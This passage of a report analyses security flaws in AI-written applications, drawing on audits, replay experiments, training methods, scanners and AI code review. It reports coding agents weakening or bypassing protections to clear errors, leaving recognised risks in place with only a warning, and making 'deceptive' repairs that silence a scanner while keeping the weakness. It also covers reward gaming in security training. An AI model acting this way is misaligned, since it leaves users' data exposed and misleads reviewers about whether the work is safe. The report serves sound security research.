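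The paper does not specify whether a missing row-level security policy, like the one that left the club's `profiles` table open, counts as a backend flaw or a configuration flaw. The SQL that creates a table could reasonably go under either. If the researchers counted missing policies as configuration flaws, they found at most one access-control flaw of this kind in 200 applications, which would be surprising given how many open Supabase databases other researchers have found. They more likely counted most of them as backend flaws, but the published totals cannot confirm this.

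Under the earlier version's rules, the researchers dismissed a finding about a missing check in the application if the database's row-level security blocked the request anyway. They did not report how many applications lacked both the check and the database rule. The code alone may not show whether an application has the rule, because an owner can turn on row-level security in Supabase's dashboard without changing the repository.

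Bad settings mattered more in the handling of passwords and keys. In the earlier version, 180 of the 1,471 flaws were in configuration, and 130 of those were cryptographic failures, a category that includes exposed secrets and weak default keys. For example, one application used secret keys that were publicly known unless its owner supplied others, which is an insecure default even in MITRE's narrower sense.

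### Eight ways the flaws arose

To find out how the flaws arose, two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, its history and any surrounding comments. Each gave the cause of each flaw a short label, and together they merged the labels into eight groups. The counts below come from the earlier version, and the names are simplified.

| Cause | What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | The code needed a protection that the request did not mention | 646 (43.9%) |
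| Design made for a demo | The agent chose an insecure shortcut to make the application easy to show | 237 (16.1%) |
| Fix that loosened a control | The agent cleared an error by weakening or bypassing a protection | 213 (14.5%) |
| Incomplete change | The agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it | 185 (12.6%) |
| Forgotten task | A comment marked the security work as unfinished, and nobody finished it | 102 (6.9%) |
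| Step left to the user | Safety depended on something the user had to do before or after publication | 68 (4.6%) |
| Insecure instruction | The project's own instructions asked for something unsafe | 11 (0.7%) |
| Invented function | The code relied on a technical feature that did not exist | 9 (0.6%) |

In the revised version, the first three causes account for 55.5%, 14.7% and 8.4% of the flaws. That is about 658, 174 and 100 flaws, which leaves 254 for the other five causes.

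Unstated rules are the closest match to the club's open table. In one application, an endpoint that recalculated which hashtags were popular accepted requests without checking who sent them. In another, the agent inserted text from an outside service into a page without making it safe to display, which allowed cross-site scripting. Like the open table, both features seem fine in normal use.

Designs made for a demo can stay in place after the application goes live. One application used the browser to store the tokens that gave it access to users' accounts on another service. Its `encrypt` function only converted them to base64, which anyone can reverse, and a comment described this as suitable for a demo. Another application saved each user's record in the browser, including whether the user was an administrator, and relied on that copy to decide what the user could do. An ordinary user could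 edit the record in their own browser to claim administrator rights.

Agents also loosened controls to clear errors, as an assistant might by adding a policy of `true` to fix the club's empty profile page. In one project, the agent got uploads working by adding the upload page to a list of pages that skip the login check. Another project had a comment that Supabase's login system was broken, above code that compared the user's entry with one email address and password written into the program. The login then worked, but the password was in a public repository. In the earlier version, the researchers rated 85.0% of the flaws in this group as high or critical, compared with 66.7% of those from unstated rules.

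The less common causes show that a project can contain the right protection and still be open to attack. One agent wrote a check for a secret key and applied it to a new group of endpoints, but not to 11 older ones. Another left a note to add password verification to the sign-in page later, and until then the page logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. A third wrote a backup routine that saved the database to files, assuming the user would keep them out of GitHub. The user published them, along with scrambled copies of people's passwords.

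The last two causes are rare. One project's instructions required the agent to hide an OpenAI API key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount and is trivial to reverse. In another, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed every time, but the program caught the error and continued without encryption.

These labels are judgments that Deng and colleagues made afterward from the code and its history, usually without the conversation in which the user asked for the feature. They acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only if the project's files preserved it. The largest group has the same problem, because if a user told the agent to skip the login, or asked for a protection that the agent left out, the result could look exactly like an unstated rule. That group's share also rose from 43.9% to 55.5% between versions,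 so it is safer to conclude that missing protections were the most common problem than to rely on either percentage.

### AI auditors and AI-written code

An AI auditor may miss the same things as the AI that wrote the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that favours review by agents, concedes that the writer and reviewer can share blind spots when both are models from the same family. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test in which models reviewed their own code for security problems. All 89 pieces of code had mathematically proven flaws, and the models recognized 70 as vulnerable and missed 19.

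Deng and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from two companies, but could not remove it. No person searched the applications from scratch, so any flaw that all four audits missed is absent from the results. People also did not review the 838 candidates that the validation agent rejected. Mistakes at either stage would make the true number of flaws higher than 1,186.

False alarms would have the opposite effect, and AI auditors produce many of them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI-based and traditional detectors on large software projects and found that 424 of the 621 reports checked by hand were wrong. Deng and colleagues' audit therefore needed its human review, but that review had weaknesses. The reviewers read the AI's report on each flaw before deciding, and they knew that AI had written every application. They accepted 92% of the candidates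 that reached them.

Even so, false alarms are unlikely to explain the 91%. An application would drop out of the count only if the reviewers were wrong about every flaw in it, and in the earlier version, about three-quarters of the affected applications had at least three flaws.

### No comparable figure for human-written applications

The audit had no control group of human-written applications, so it cannot show whether AI made these flaws more common. Four AI audits followed by a human review might also find a flaw in most small applications that people wrote. The AI audits took 128 hours of computing time for all 200 applications, so the team could have run the same process on live open-source applications of similar size that predate coding agents.

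The earlier version used OWASP's figures as a substitute. It compared the 75.5% of AI-written applications that had broken access control with OWASP's rate of about 3.7%, and concluded that vibe-coded applications had rates of flaws up to 20 times higher. The revised version still includes OWASP's rates but labels them "for reference only".

The two percentages measure different things. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) states that, on average, 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in the category. That sounds like the share of applications with any access-control flaw. But OWASP asked its contributors how many applications had each weakness, so the figure appears to be an average over the 40 weaknesses. Suppose that each of the 40 occurred in 3.73% of applications, independently of the others. The share of applications with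 at least one would then be:

**1 − (1 − 0.0373)⁴⁰ ≈ 78%**

That is higher than the audit's 64.0%. The true share is probably lower than 78%, because the weaknesses are not independent: a badly built application tends to have several. But the example shows that most applications could have some access-control flaw even at a rate of 3.73% per weakness. According to Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized*, OWASP has also stated that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. Both figures can describe the same applications only if 3.73% is an average per weakness.

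The testing also differed. OWASP's data cover more than 2.8 million applications but, according to OWASP, mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically. Automated tests often miss faulty access rules, whereas Deng and colleagues' auditors read each application's source code and could work out what the application was for.

*SWE-chat* does include human-written code, though it compares commits rather than finished applications. A static scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in commits a person and an agent wrote together, and 0.12 in those a person wrote alone. This is some evidence that code is safer when people stay involved. But the tasks may have differed, as in Kraishan's comparison, and the scanner mostly looks for flaws such as SQL injection, so the result is weak evidence about access rules.

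The audit covered only open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, so its results may also not extend to other kinds of projects. A company's private application may have had a professional security review, while a beginner who uses an app builder may never put the code on GitHub. The sports club's website would probably be in that second group, which the audit did not sample.

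## Security instructions, stronger models and model training

If most flaws are missing protections that nobody requested, requesting those protections might be enough to prevent them. Deng and colleagues tested this on flaws from their own audit. They returned a coding agent to the point before each flaw arose and asked for the same feature again, varying the instructions and the model.

### Replaying 70 real flaws

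Deng and colleagues randomly picked 70 flaws from those they could reproduce and judge clearly. These cover seven of the eight causes in the audit, excluding invented functions, which are hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they either restored the project to the previous commit or removed only the faulty code. They then wrote a prompt for the original feature, ran the agent, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had returned.

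The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three sizes of an OpenAI model, with a short prompt like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. One added a security-hardening skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. No prompt revealed the flaw. Each condition had 210 runs, three for each of the 70 flaws, for a total of 1,680.

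| Condition | Flaw returned | Change from baseline, in points (rough 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | |
| "Ready for production" added to the prompt | 11.0% | −14.8 (±11) |
| Security-hardening skill | 11.9% | −13.8 (±11) |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% | −2.9 (±12) |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% | −1.9 (±12) |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | +20.0 (±13) |
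| Smaller model (Luna) | 39.5% | +13.8 (±13) |
| Larger model (Sol) | 26.2% | +0.5 (±12) |

Every task had already produced a security flaw once, which makes the sample harder than ordinary work, but the researchers counted only that original flaw and not any new ones. The baseline figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AI-written features that are insecure.

The margins are estimates from the published totals. Three runs of the same flaw under the same condition tend to agree, so 210 runs provide less information than 210 independent ones would. If the runs were independent, about 54% of the 560 groups of three would have had mixed results. Only 123 groups (22%) did, which implies a correlation of about 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.54, or 0.6, within each group. The variance of a condition's rate then grows by a factor of:

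**1 + (3 − 1) × 0.6 = 2.2**

The 210 runs therefore give about as much information as 95 independent runs, and the margin of error for the production-ready prompt widens from 7 points to 11. These margins are probably somewhat too wide, because all conditions used the same 70 flaws and some of the variation cancels out when they are compared. Even if the only uncertainty were the agent's randomness on these flaws, the margin would still be about 5 points. The production-ready prompt, the hardening skill and the detailed prompt therefore had real effects, while asking for good structure or a review made no measurable difference.

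### Why a detailed prompt made things worse

The detailed prompt asked for the same feature as the short one but added technical instructions. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that the agents followed these instructions literally and used less of their own judgment about security.

If the sports club's treasurer asks for a website where members can see their profiles, the agent has to decide how to protect the profile table. If he instead pastes in a specification that lists the columns, the query and the page layout, the agent may build exactly that, with no access rule. None of the detailed prompts in the experiment stated the missing security rule, so the experiment does not show that detail itself is harmful.

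The instructions also worked better against some causes than others:

| Cause of the original flaw | Flaws | Baseline | Production-ready | Hardening skill | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | 22 | 24% | 6% | 9% | 36% |
| Design made for a demo | 14 | 31% | 12% | 12% | 55% |
| Incomplete change | 10 | 13% | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| Fix that loosened a control | 9 | 48% | 26% | 26% | 56% |
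| Forgotten task | 7 | 29% | 14% | 29% | 52% |
| Step left to the user | 4 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Insecure instruction | 4 | 8% | 25% | 0% | 58% |

The last two rows each have 12 runs per condition, so a single run changes a figure by 8 points. Unstated rules caused over half of the flaws in the audit but make up less than a third of this sample. Weighting each cause by its share of the flaws in the audit gives about 25% for the baseline, 8% for the production-ready prompt and 11% for the skill, so the uneven sample does not explain the result.

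The phrase "ready for production" does not mention security, yet it worked as well as a file of security instructions. The agent could evidently have added many of the missing protections, but left them out because the short prompt sounded like a request for something simple. Deng and colleagues did not report whether the features worked, so the experiment cannot show whether either instruction led to more broken code.

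### Noticing a risk without fixing it

The flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognized the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues suggest that the harness should stop an agent from finishing while a risk it has recognized remains unresolved.

The 20.7% figure probably understates how often the agents recognized a risk, since an agent can recognize one without mentioning it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents directly about their vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Deng and colleagues examined only the runs that failed, so they could not tell how often an agent that noticed a risk went on to fix it.

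Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure of review in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They had GPT-5.4 mini repair its code over five rounds, guided by a model that read the code and judged its security. The share of programs that the judge rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed hidden tests of function and security did not improve. When the feedback came instead from attacks that the researchers' system had run against the program, the share passing the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%. The tasks were short, but the results suggest that feedback from a successful attack helps an agent more than rereading its own code.

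### What three model sizes can show

The smallest GPT-5.6 model reintroduced the flaw in 39.5% of runs, the middle one in 25.7% and the largest in 26.2%. Moving from the smallest to the middle size lowered the rate about as much as adding "ready for production", though the difference between the two sizes only just exceeds its margin of error.

The data from Deng and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the gains from stronger models diminish and even reverse. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the largest model could be clearly better or clearly worse than the middle one. The largest model did better on demo designs and loosened controls and worse on most of the other causes, but those groups are small enough for chance to explain the pattern.

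One strength of the comparison is that the three models come from the same company and generation, so a difference between them probably reflects capability more than a change in training policy. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show whether a newer generation or another company's model would be safer. The experiment did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

### Security requirements and working code

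An instruction can also specify the protections. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, whose baseline results on BaxBench appeared earlier, tested this with a tool that matches words in the task to requirements in a security manual. It gives the model those requirements, but no example code or information about the benchmark's attacks. A comparison condition warned the model about the exact flaws that the benchmark tests. The table totals the results for the three set-ups, each with 28 programs.

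| Out of 84 programs | No reminder | Requirements supplied | Warned of the tested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| Worked and survived every attack | 51 | 49 | 58 |
| Secure share of working programs | 70% | 84% | 87% |

Supplying the requirements raised the share of working programs that were secure, but fewer programs worked, so the number that were both secure and working hardly changed. Comparing the shares is also slightly biased against the baseline, because the programs that stopped working might have been the harder ones to secure.

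Some programs failed when given the requirements because they were stricter than the tests allowed. In one set-up, six programs worked without the requirements but not with them, and four of these rejected the test's inputs. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret the benchmark supplied. The other two of the six had ordinary coding errors. A minimum password length is reasonable in a new application, but adding one to an existing application could lock out real users.

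A second benchmark, with 59 short Python tasks, showed a similar trade-off. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The share that passed both sets of tests rose from 20% to 31%, but this increase could be due to chance.

Security warnings also work better when they are relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that identifies the flaws a task is likely to invite and warns the model about them. In one Python test, 90.8% of the resulting code was safe, compared with 40.1% when the warnings named randomly chosen flaws. On BaxBench, the method balanced security and function better than the others compared, with a modest loss of working code.

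Most projects give their agents no security instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 agent instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, in which only 14.8% contained anything about security. Such instructions will therefore protect few applications unless toolmakers add them, rather than relying on users to remember.

### Fine-tuning on secure and insecure code

Training could make the instruction unnecessary. A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole program is the product of these:

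**P(program) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)**

Each factor depends on the request and on all the earlier tokens. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples to change these probabilities. A training pair might contain the same request with two versions of an access policy:

```sql
using ( auth.uid() = user_id )   -- secure
using ( true )                   -- insecure
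```

The training program gives the model the request and the code up to the opening bracket, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each ending. It adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the secure ending more probable and the insecure one less probable. It repeats this over thousands of pairs, usually mixed with ordinary programming tasks so that the model can still write working code.

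A simpler method trains only on secure examples and raises the probability of every token in them. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) argues that this reinforces the whole program too evenly, because only a few tokens determine whether it is secure. Training on pairs of secure and insecure programs can concentrate on the tokens that differ.

The right access rule depends on the table, so the examples also need enough context to show who should see the data. For example, the condition `true` would be correct on the club's public `fixtures` table.

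*GenSIaC*, from November 2025, fine-tuned models on configuration files. The researchers used the GLITCH scanner to find about 11,000 Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts with security smells. GPT-4 wrote a request to match each script, and the researchers inserted a comment naming the problem above each weak line. Another 11,000 examples taught the models to add such comments to existing scripts. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. This takes far less computing power than training the whole model.

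The main score was F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of weaknesses that the model detects. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 when writing scripts | F1 when inspecting scripts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B before training | 0.276 | 0.303 |
| CodeLlama 13B after training | 0.771 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4, without this training | 0.549 | 0.592 |

After training, the scripts' score for correct function rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on brief requests and from 0.85 to 0.98 on detailed ones. GPT-4 assigned these scores by reading the scripts, and nobody deployed them.

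The F1 score measures whether the model reports a weakness, not whether it avoids one. In the training examples, the hard-coded password stays in the script under a comment warning against it. This is sensible when only the user can supply a safe password, but it trains the model to point out a risk and leave it in place, which Deng and colleagues criticized. The trained model also remained worse than GPT-4 on addresses open to every network, the smell closest to an exposed database. The models are now old, and the study did not cover Terraform.

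### Security tests as a reward

Researchers in 2026 have used security tests to decide which code a model should learn from. For *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 679 tasks from past security fixes in 344 real projects. They had a model write tests that check whether an attack succeeds, regardless of which defence the code uses. For example, code should pass whether it refuses a stranger's request for a private page or redirects them to the login page. Tests written by the projects' developers wrongly rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, often because they expected one particular fix, while the new tests wrongly rejected 2.8%. Both sets of tests caught about 98% of insecure solutions.

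The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had written and that passed both the functional and security tests. They then tested the fine-tuned model on SusVibes and on 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks.

| Model | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: works and secure | New tasks: works | New tasks: works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
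| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% | 92.7% | 18.3% |

Training therefore did not reduce the share of solutions that worked. But most of the security gain on SusVibes came from producing more working solutions. Among those, the secure share rose only from about 16% to 21%. If it had stayed at 16%, the secure-pass rate would still have risen to about 4.6%. The counts are also small, with secure, working solutions increasing from about four to 11 out of 186.

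Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. In that method, the model writes several programs for a task, each program receives a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring programs more probable. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a simple form of the reward:

**reward = α × functionality score + β × security score**

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The scanner found no security problems in a small evaluation, which is therefore little evidence about whether the security part works.

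If training rewarded only security, a model could earn the reward by writing an empty program, which has no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes programs that are much shorter than the model's original answer or structured very differently from it. Such checks discourage empty answers but don't prove that the program works.

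Training can also raise a model's security score without making its code more secure. Le and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with three security rewards, each weighted equally with functional test results. The table shows the share of 164 unseen tasks for which the trained model wrote a working program that passed hidden security tests.

| Source of the security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
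|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Model trained to score code | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks run against the program | 49.3% | 68.7% |

All three rewards kept rising during training, but the smaller model's results on the hidden tests eventually fell when it was trained with the scanner or the scoring model. The attack-based reward was harder to game because the program had to behave safely when it ran. The researchers withheld the security reward only when an attack had visibly succeeded, because penalizing sound code would have pushed the models towards overcautious programs that worked less well. Adding the attacks to either of the other rewards raised the larger model's score further, to 71% and 77%.

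*SecPI* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more secure code after being trained to consider likely flaws unprompted before writing it. Across four open models, the share of secure code rose by up to 23% on average, and the number of programs that were both secure and working rose by up to 9%, with no loss of function.

### Which instructions improve access rules

None of these experiments measured how an instruction affects the rules that decide who can read whose data, so the best evidence is indirect. The production-ready prompt and the hardening skill greatly reduced flaws from unstated rules, which in the audit were most often broken access control or injection. Sun and colleagues' general security reminder also helped on tasks that included authorization, but their score combines seven types of flaw. Vargas and colleagues' basic guidelines for cloud settings, which included blocking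 public access, sharply raised scanner pass rates, but those rates also combine many checks.

Models do not reliably implement an access rule even when it is stated outright. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested models on turning written policies into Rego, a language for access rules. When the models wrote the rules directly, they left out the ownership condition in 60% of rules for policies that depended on ownership. A policy for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a rule that admits every nurse. The models also left out the status condition in 44% of rules for policies that depended on a record's status. These faulty rules were valid code, so a syntax check would have passed them.

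*SecProbe* (2026) describes a similar case with a coding agent. The task required the agent to serve files only to registered callers and to check registration separately from the file's location. The agent restricted the location correctly, but a guest could still download the file. An instruction such as "each member may see only their own profile" therefore still needs a test in which one member requests another's profile.

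Deng and colleagues assigned every flaw to an OWASP category, so they could get closer to an answer with the data they already have. But if access control makes up the same share of the replay as of the audit, about 20 of the 70 flaws are of this type. That would give 60 runs per condition and a margin of roughly 20 points, so even a reduction as large as the one from the production-ready prompt could be due to chance.

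## Scanners and code review

Instructions and training affect how often an assistant writes flawed code. Scanners and reviewers can lower the chance that a flaw is released, but a missing access rule is among the hardest flaws to detect.

### What a scanner can match

The invoice shop might run on code like this invented example, which has two security flaws:

```python
DB_PASSWORD = "winter-sale-7"
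db = connect(user="shop", password=DB_PASSWORD)

@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.find_one("invoices", id=invoice_id)
```

A static scanner parses the file into a tree of assignments, calls and values, then compares the tree with its rules. One rule might match any variable whose name contains "password" and whose value is a fixed string, as in the first line. To find an open firewall rule in Terraform, the scanner looks for an inbound rule with the address range `0.0.0.0/0` and a database port. Both patterns are suspicious in any project, so the scanner's makers can write the rules without knowing what the program is for.

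The second flaw is in the last line, which fetches whichever invoice the customer asks for. The repair adds one condition:

```python
    return db.find_one("invoices", id=invoice_id, owner=current_user.id)
```

Without that condition, the code contains no suspicious pattern. Scanners have some authorization rules, but these look for a standard guard such as `@login_required`, which is present. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar endpoint as its example and points out that the same code would be correct if invoices were shared documents. A rule against every lookup by ID would also flag the sports club's public match dates. The ownership check might also be elsewhere, such as in code that runs before the endpoint. A missing rule is easier to find when the platform has a fixed place for it, as Supabase does with row-level security.

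Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 25 open-source applications with 30 published access-control flaws. Neither scanner reported any of the flaws, and only 66 of Semgrep's 6,398 alerts concerned a relevant file or endpoint. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 69 endpoints before and after developers repaired an access-control flaw. Semgrep flagged 17% of the flawed versions and 16% of the repaired ones, so its alerts were almost no help in telling them apart. CodeQL flagged none, because none of the queries it ran dealt with who owns a particular record.

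Scanners often misclassify AI-written code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanner results with human-checked labels for 1,080 samples. Semgrep's results matched the labels for 65% of samples and CodeQL's for 61%. Because 61% of the samples were secure, calling every sample secure would have been as accurate as using CodeQL.

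### Giving scanner alerts to the assistant

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep after each line a model generated. If Semgrep raised an alert, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and had the model continue from there.

The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 73 Python tasks, chosen because scanners tend to flag their solutions. Another language model judged whether each program worked and was secure.

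| Feedback | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no scanner alerts | Output tokens | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 445 | 2 s |
| Alerts during writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 times as many | about 19 s |
| Scanner report on the finished program | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 times as many | about 16 s |
| Model's own critique, no scanner | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 times as many | about 36 s |

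All three kinds of feedback broke some programs but increased the number that both worked and were secure. The model's own critique helped almost as much as the scanner did, so the scanner's main advantage was its lower cost. Scoring the results with the scanner would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. When the scanner gave alerts during writing, the share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts in the end rose by 47 points, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12.

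These tasks favoured the scanner, but the judge still considered 39–52% of the working programs it flagged secure, so many of the alerts were false alarms. On a second set of tasks, the scanners flagged fewer than 6% of the working programs that failed a security test. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly on any benchmark when given the alerts, often because they removed the flagged code and could not rebuild the program around the replacement.

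Models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. In BaxBench, a server must use the address `0.0.0.0` to accept requests from outside its container, but Semgrep flags that setting. Although the prompt gave the task priority, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With DeepSeek, the share of working applications fell from 66% to 48%.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes an August test of a "just-in-time" pipeline, which scans and repairs each program immediately after a model writes it. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 prompts. Each model reviewed its own programs in a separate call, and the pipeline added background on the types of flaw the review reported. The model then repaired its code, and the scanners CodeQL and Bandit checked the result. In a second version, the model also received the scanners' findings before making its repairs.

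The programs started with an average of 1.34 scanner findings each. The first version reduced this by 42% to 0.78, and the second by 57% to about 0.58. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding the program did not have before. Opus 4.8's programs started with the fewest findings, an average of 0.82, and the first version reduced this by only 9%.

Part of the second version's advantage may be circular, because the model saw findings from the same scanners that scored its work. Lunghi and colleagues' results suggest the true security gain is smaller. Surikov did not measure false alarms, added time or whether the repaired programs still worked. The nine types of flaw did not include missing ownership checks.

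### Repairs that silence the scanner

A repair can clear an alert without removing the weakness. Alsaid and colleagues built TerraProbe, published in June 2026, to measure how often this happens in cloud configuration. They gave three models Terraform files, each with one Checkov alert, and asked for a minimal fix. Each model made 96 repairs, 28 to files with a planted flaw and 68 to files from real projects. The table shows the share of repairs that failed each check.

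| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alert is gone | 16.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Checkov raises no alerts at all | 89.6% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 9.4% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Terraform can plan the changes | 60.4% | 56.2% | 52.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the one from before the repair | 61.5% | 57.3% | 53.0% |

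The losses are not cumulative across rows, because each check covered all 96 repairs. The model also did not cause all of them. The prompt asked for a fix to one alert, so a file could fail the second check because of problems it already had. Many of the real files could not be planned even before the repair, because the test environment lacked something they depended on.

People then judged the repairs that had a plan to compare. They counted a repair as deceptive if it passed the scan but left the weakness in place. None of the repairs to planted flaws was deceptive. Among 14 repairs per model to real files, 10 of Gemini's were deceptive, nine of GPT-4o's and eight of Claude's. In nine of Gemini's 10, according to the paper, a policy gave access to every resource through the wildcard `*`, and the model moved the wildcard to a part of the policy that Checkov did not examine, which left the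 access unchanged.

The rate of 57–71% is a poor estimate of how often AI repairs are deceptive. It is based on 14 cases per model, and nearly all of Gemini's deceptive repairs involve one rule. When the researchers supplied missing dependencies, they could judge 31 more of Gemini's repairs to real files, and none was deceptive. If the two groups do not overlap, as the totals suggest, the rate for Gemini falls to 10 of 45, or 22%.

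The paper also has errors that make its details less certain. It labels the wildcard rule CKV2_AWS_11, which appears to be Checkov's name for a check on network traffic logs. It reports that 41 of GPT-4o's repairs and 45 of Claude's reached the last check, but gives human judgments for only 37 of each. The weakness it describes is still a risk for any team that accepts a repair once the alert disappears.

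### AI reviewers on access-control flaws

A language model can read the invoice endpoint, see that invoices belong to accounts, and work out that an ownership check is missing. Whether it does so depends heavily on how the review is organised. Duarte and colleagues tested one model, MiniMax-2.5, in three set-ups on their 30 published flaws:

| Set-up | Flaws found | Reports per application | Reports confirmed by another AI |
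|---|---|---|---|
| One agent audits the whole project | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
| An agent audits each endpoint | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| The same, but the agent must state a rule and describe a request that breaks it | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

The single agent was allowed 200 steps but used an average of 59, and usually stopped on its own. The applications had a median of 220 endpoints, so it probably never read most of them. Making the agent examine every endpoint raised the number of flaws found from three to 18. Requiring each report to include a rule and a request cut the number of reports by a third, but may not have made them more accurate. A human expert who checked a sample confirmed 42% with this requirement and 43% without it.

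The full method cost a median of $44 per application. Someone still has to read about 77 reports, and roughly half of them may be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model than MiniMax-2.5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose endpoints the system had located, while MiniMax-2.5 found 19.

Coding agents do much better when someone tells them which endpoint to check. Across Yang and colleagues' 69 pairs of flawed and repaired versions, Claude Code flagged 92% of the flawed ones and 12% of the repaired ones, while Codex flagged 97% and 23%. Both ran on a DeepSeek model, not their makers' own models, so the results reflect the harnesses more than Claude or GPT. The same DeepSeek model found only 47% of the flawed versions when it received selected code and could not explore the project.

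Even a false-alarm rate of 12% creates a lot of work when most endpoints are sound. If five of an application's 220 endpoints were flawed and Claude Code's rates applied to all of them, it would flag about 4.6 of the flawed endpoints and 26 of the 215 sound ones. Only about 15% of its reports would identify real flaws. At a median of 167 seconds per endpoint, the review would take about ten hours unless several agents worked at once.

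Reviewers can also miss a faulty check that looks right. Yang and colleagues describe an endpoint that deletes a user's access token, the credential that lets programs act for that user. The code checks whether the caller may delete the token, but it uses the caller's own ID as the owner's, so the check always passes. The DeepSeek model reported no problems when it audited this code.

Yang and colleagues therefore built FLINT, a tool that lets a model propose which data needs protection but accepts a check only after a conventional program has traced where its values come from. FLINT found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each one with a working attack. The code checked the wrong thing in 41 cases and had no check in 40. However, FLINT was more cautious than the coding agents and flagged 27% of the repaired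 endpoints.

That search also provides a partial human baseline, which Deng and colleagues' audit lacked. At least 77% of these established applications, which include Gitea and Grafana, had an access-control flaw, compared with 64% of the AI-written applications in the audit. The comparison is rough, because the established applications are probably much larger, the methods differed, and assistants may have written some of their recent code. Still, it weakens the 64% as evidence that AI writes worse access rules than people do.

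Reviewing each change before it enters a project is cheaper than auditing the whole application. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced a flaw into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, at an average of $0.44 and 1.4 minutes per change. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly.

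OpenAI and Anthropic also offer harnesses made for security review, and the university researchers tested both. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 points lower than the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's harness had a detection rate 7.7 points higher than ordinary Claude Code, at about ten times the cost. The flaws were in C, C++ and Rust, and the benchmark does not measure false alarms, so these figures are only a rough guide to reviews of access rules.

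### Why asking the author to check often fails

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking the agent to review its changes made no measurable difference. The agent might have relied too heavily on its earlier reasoning, the request might have been too vague, or the agent might not have been required to act on what it found.

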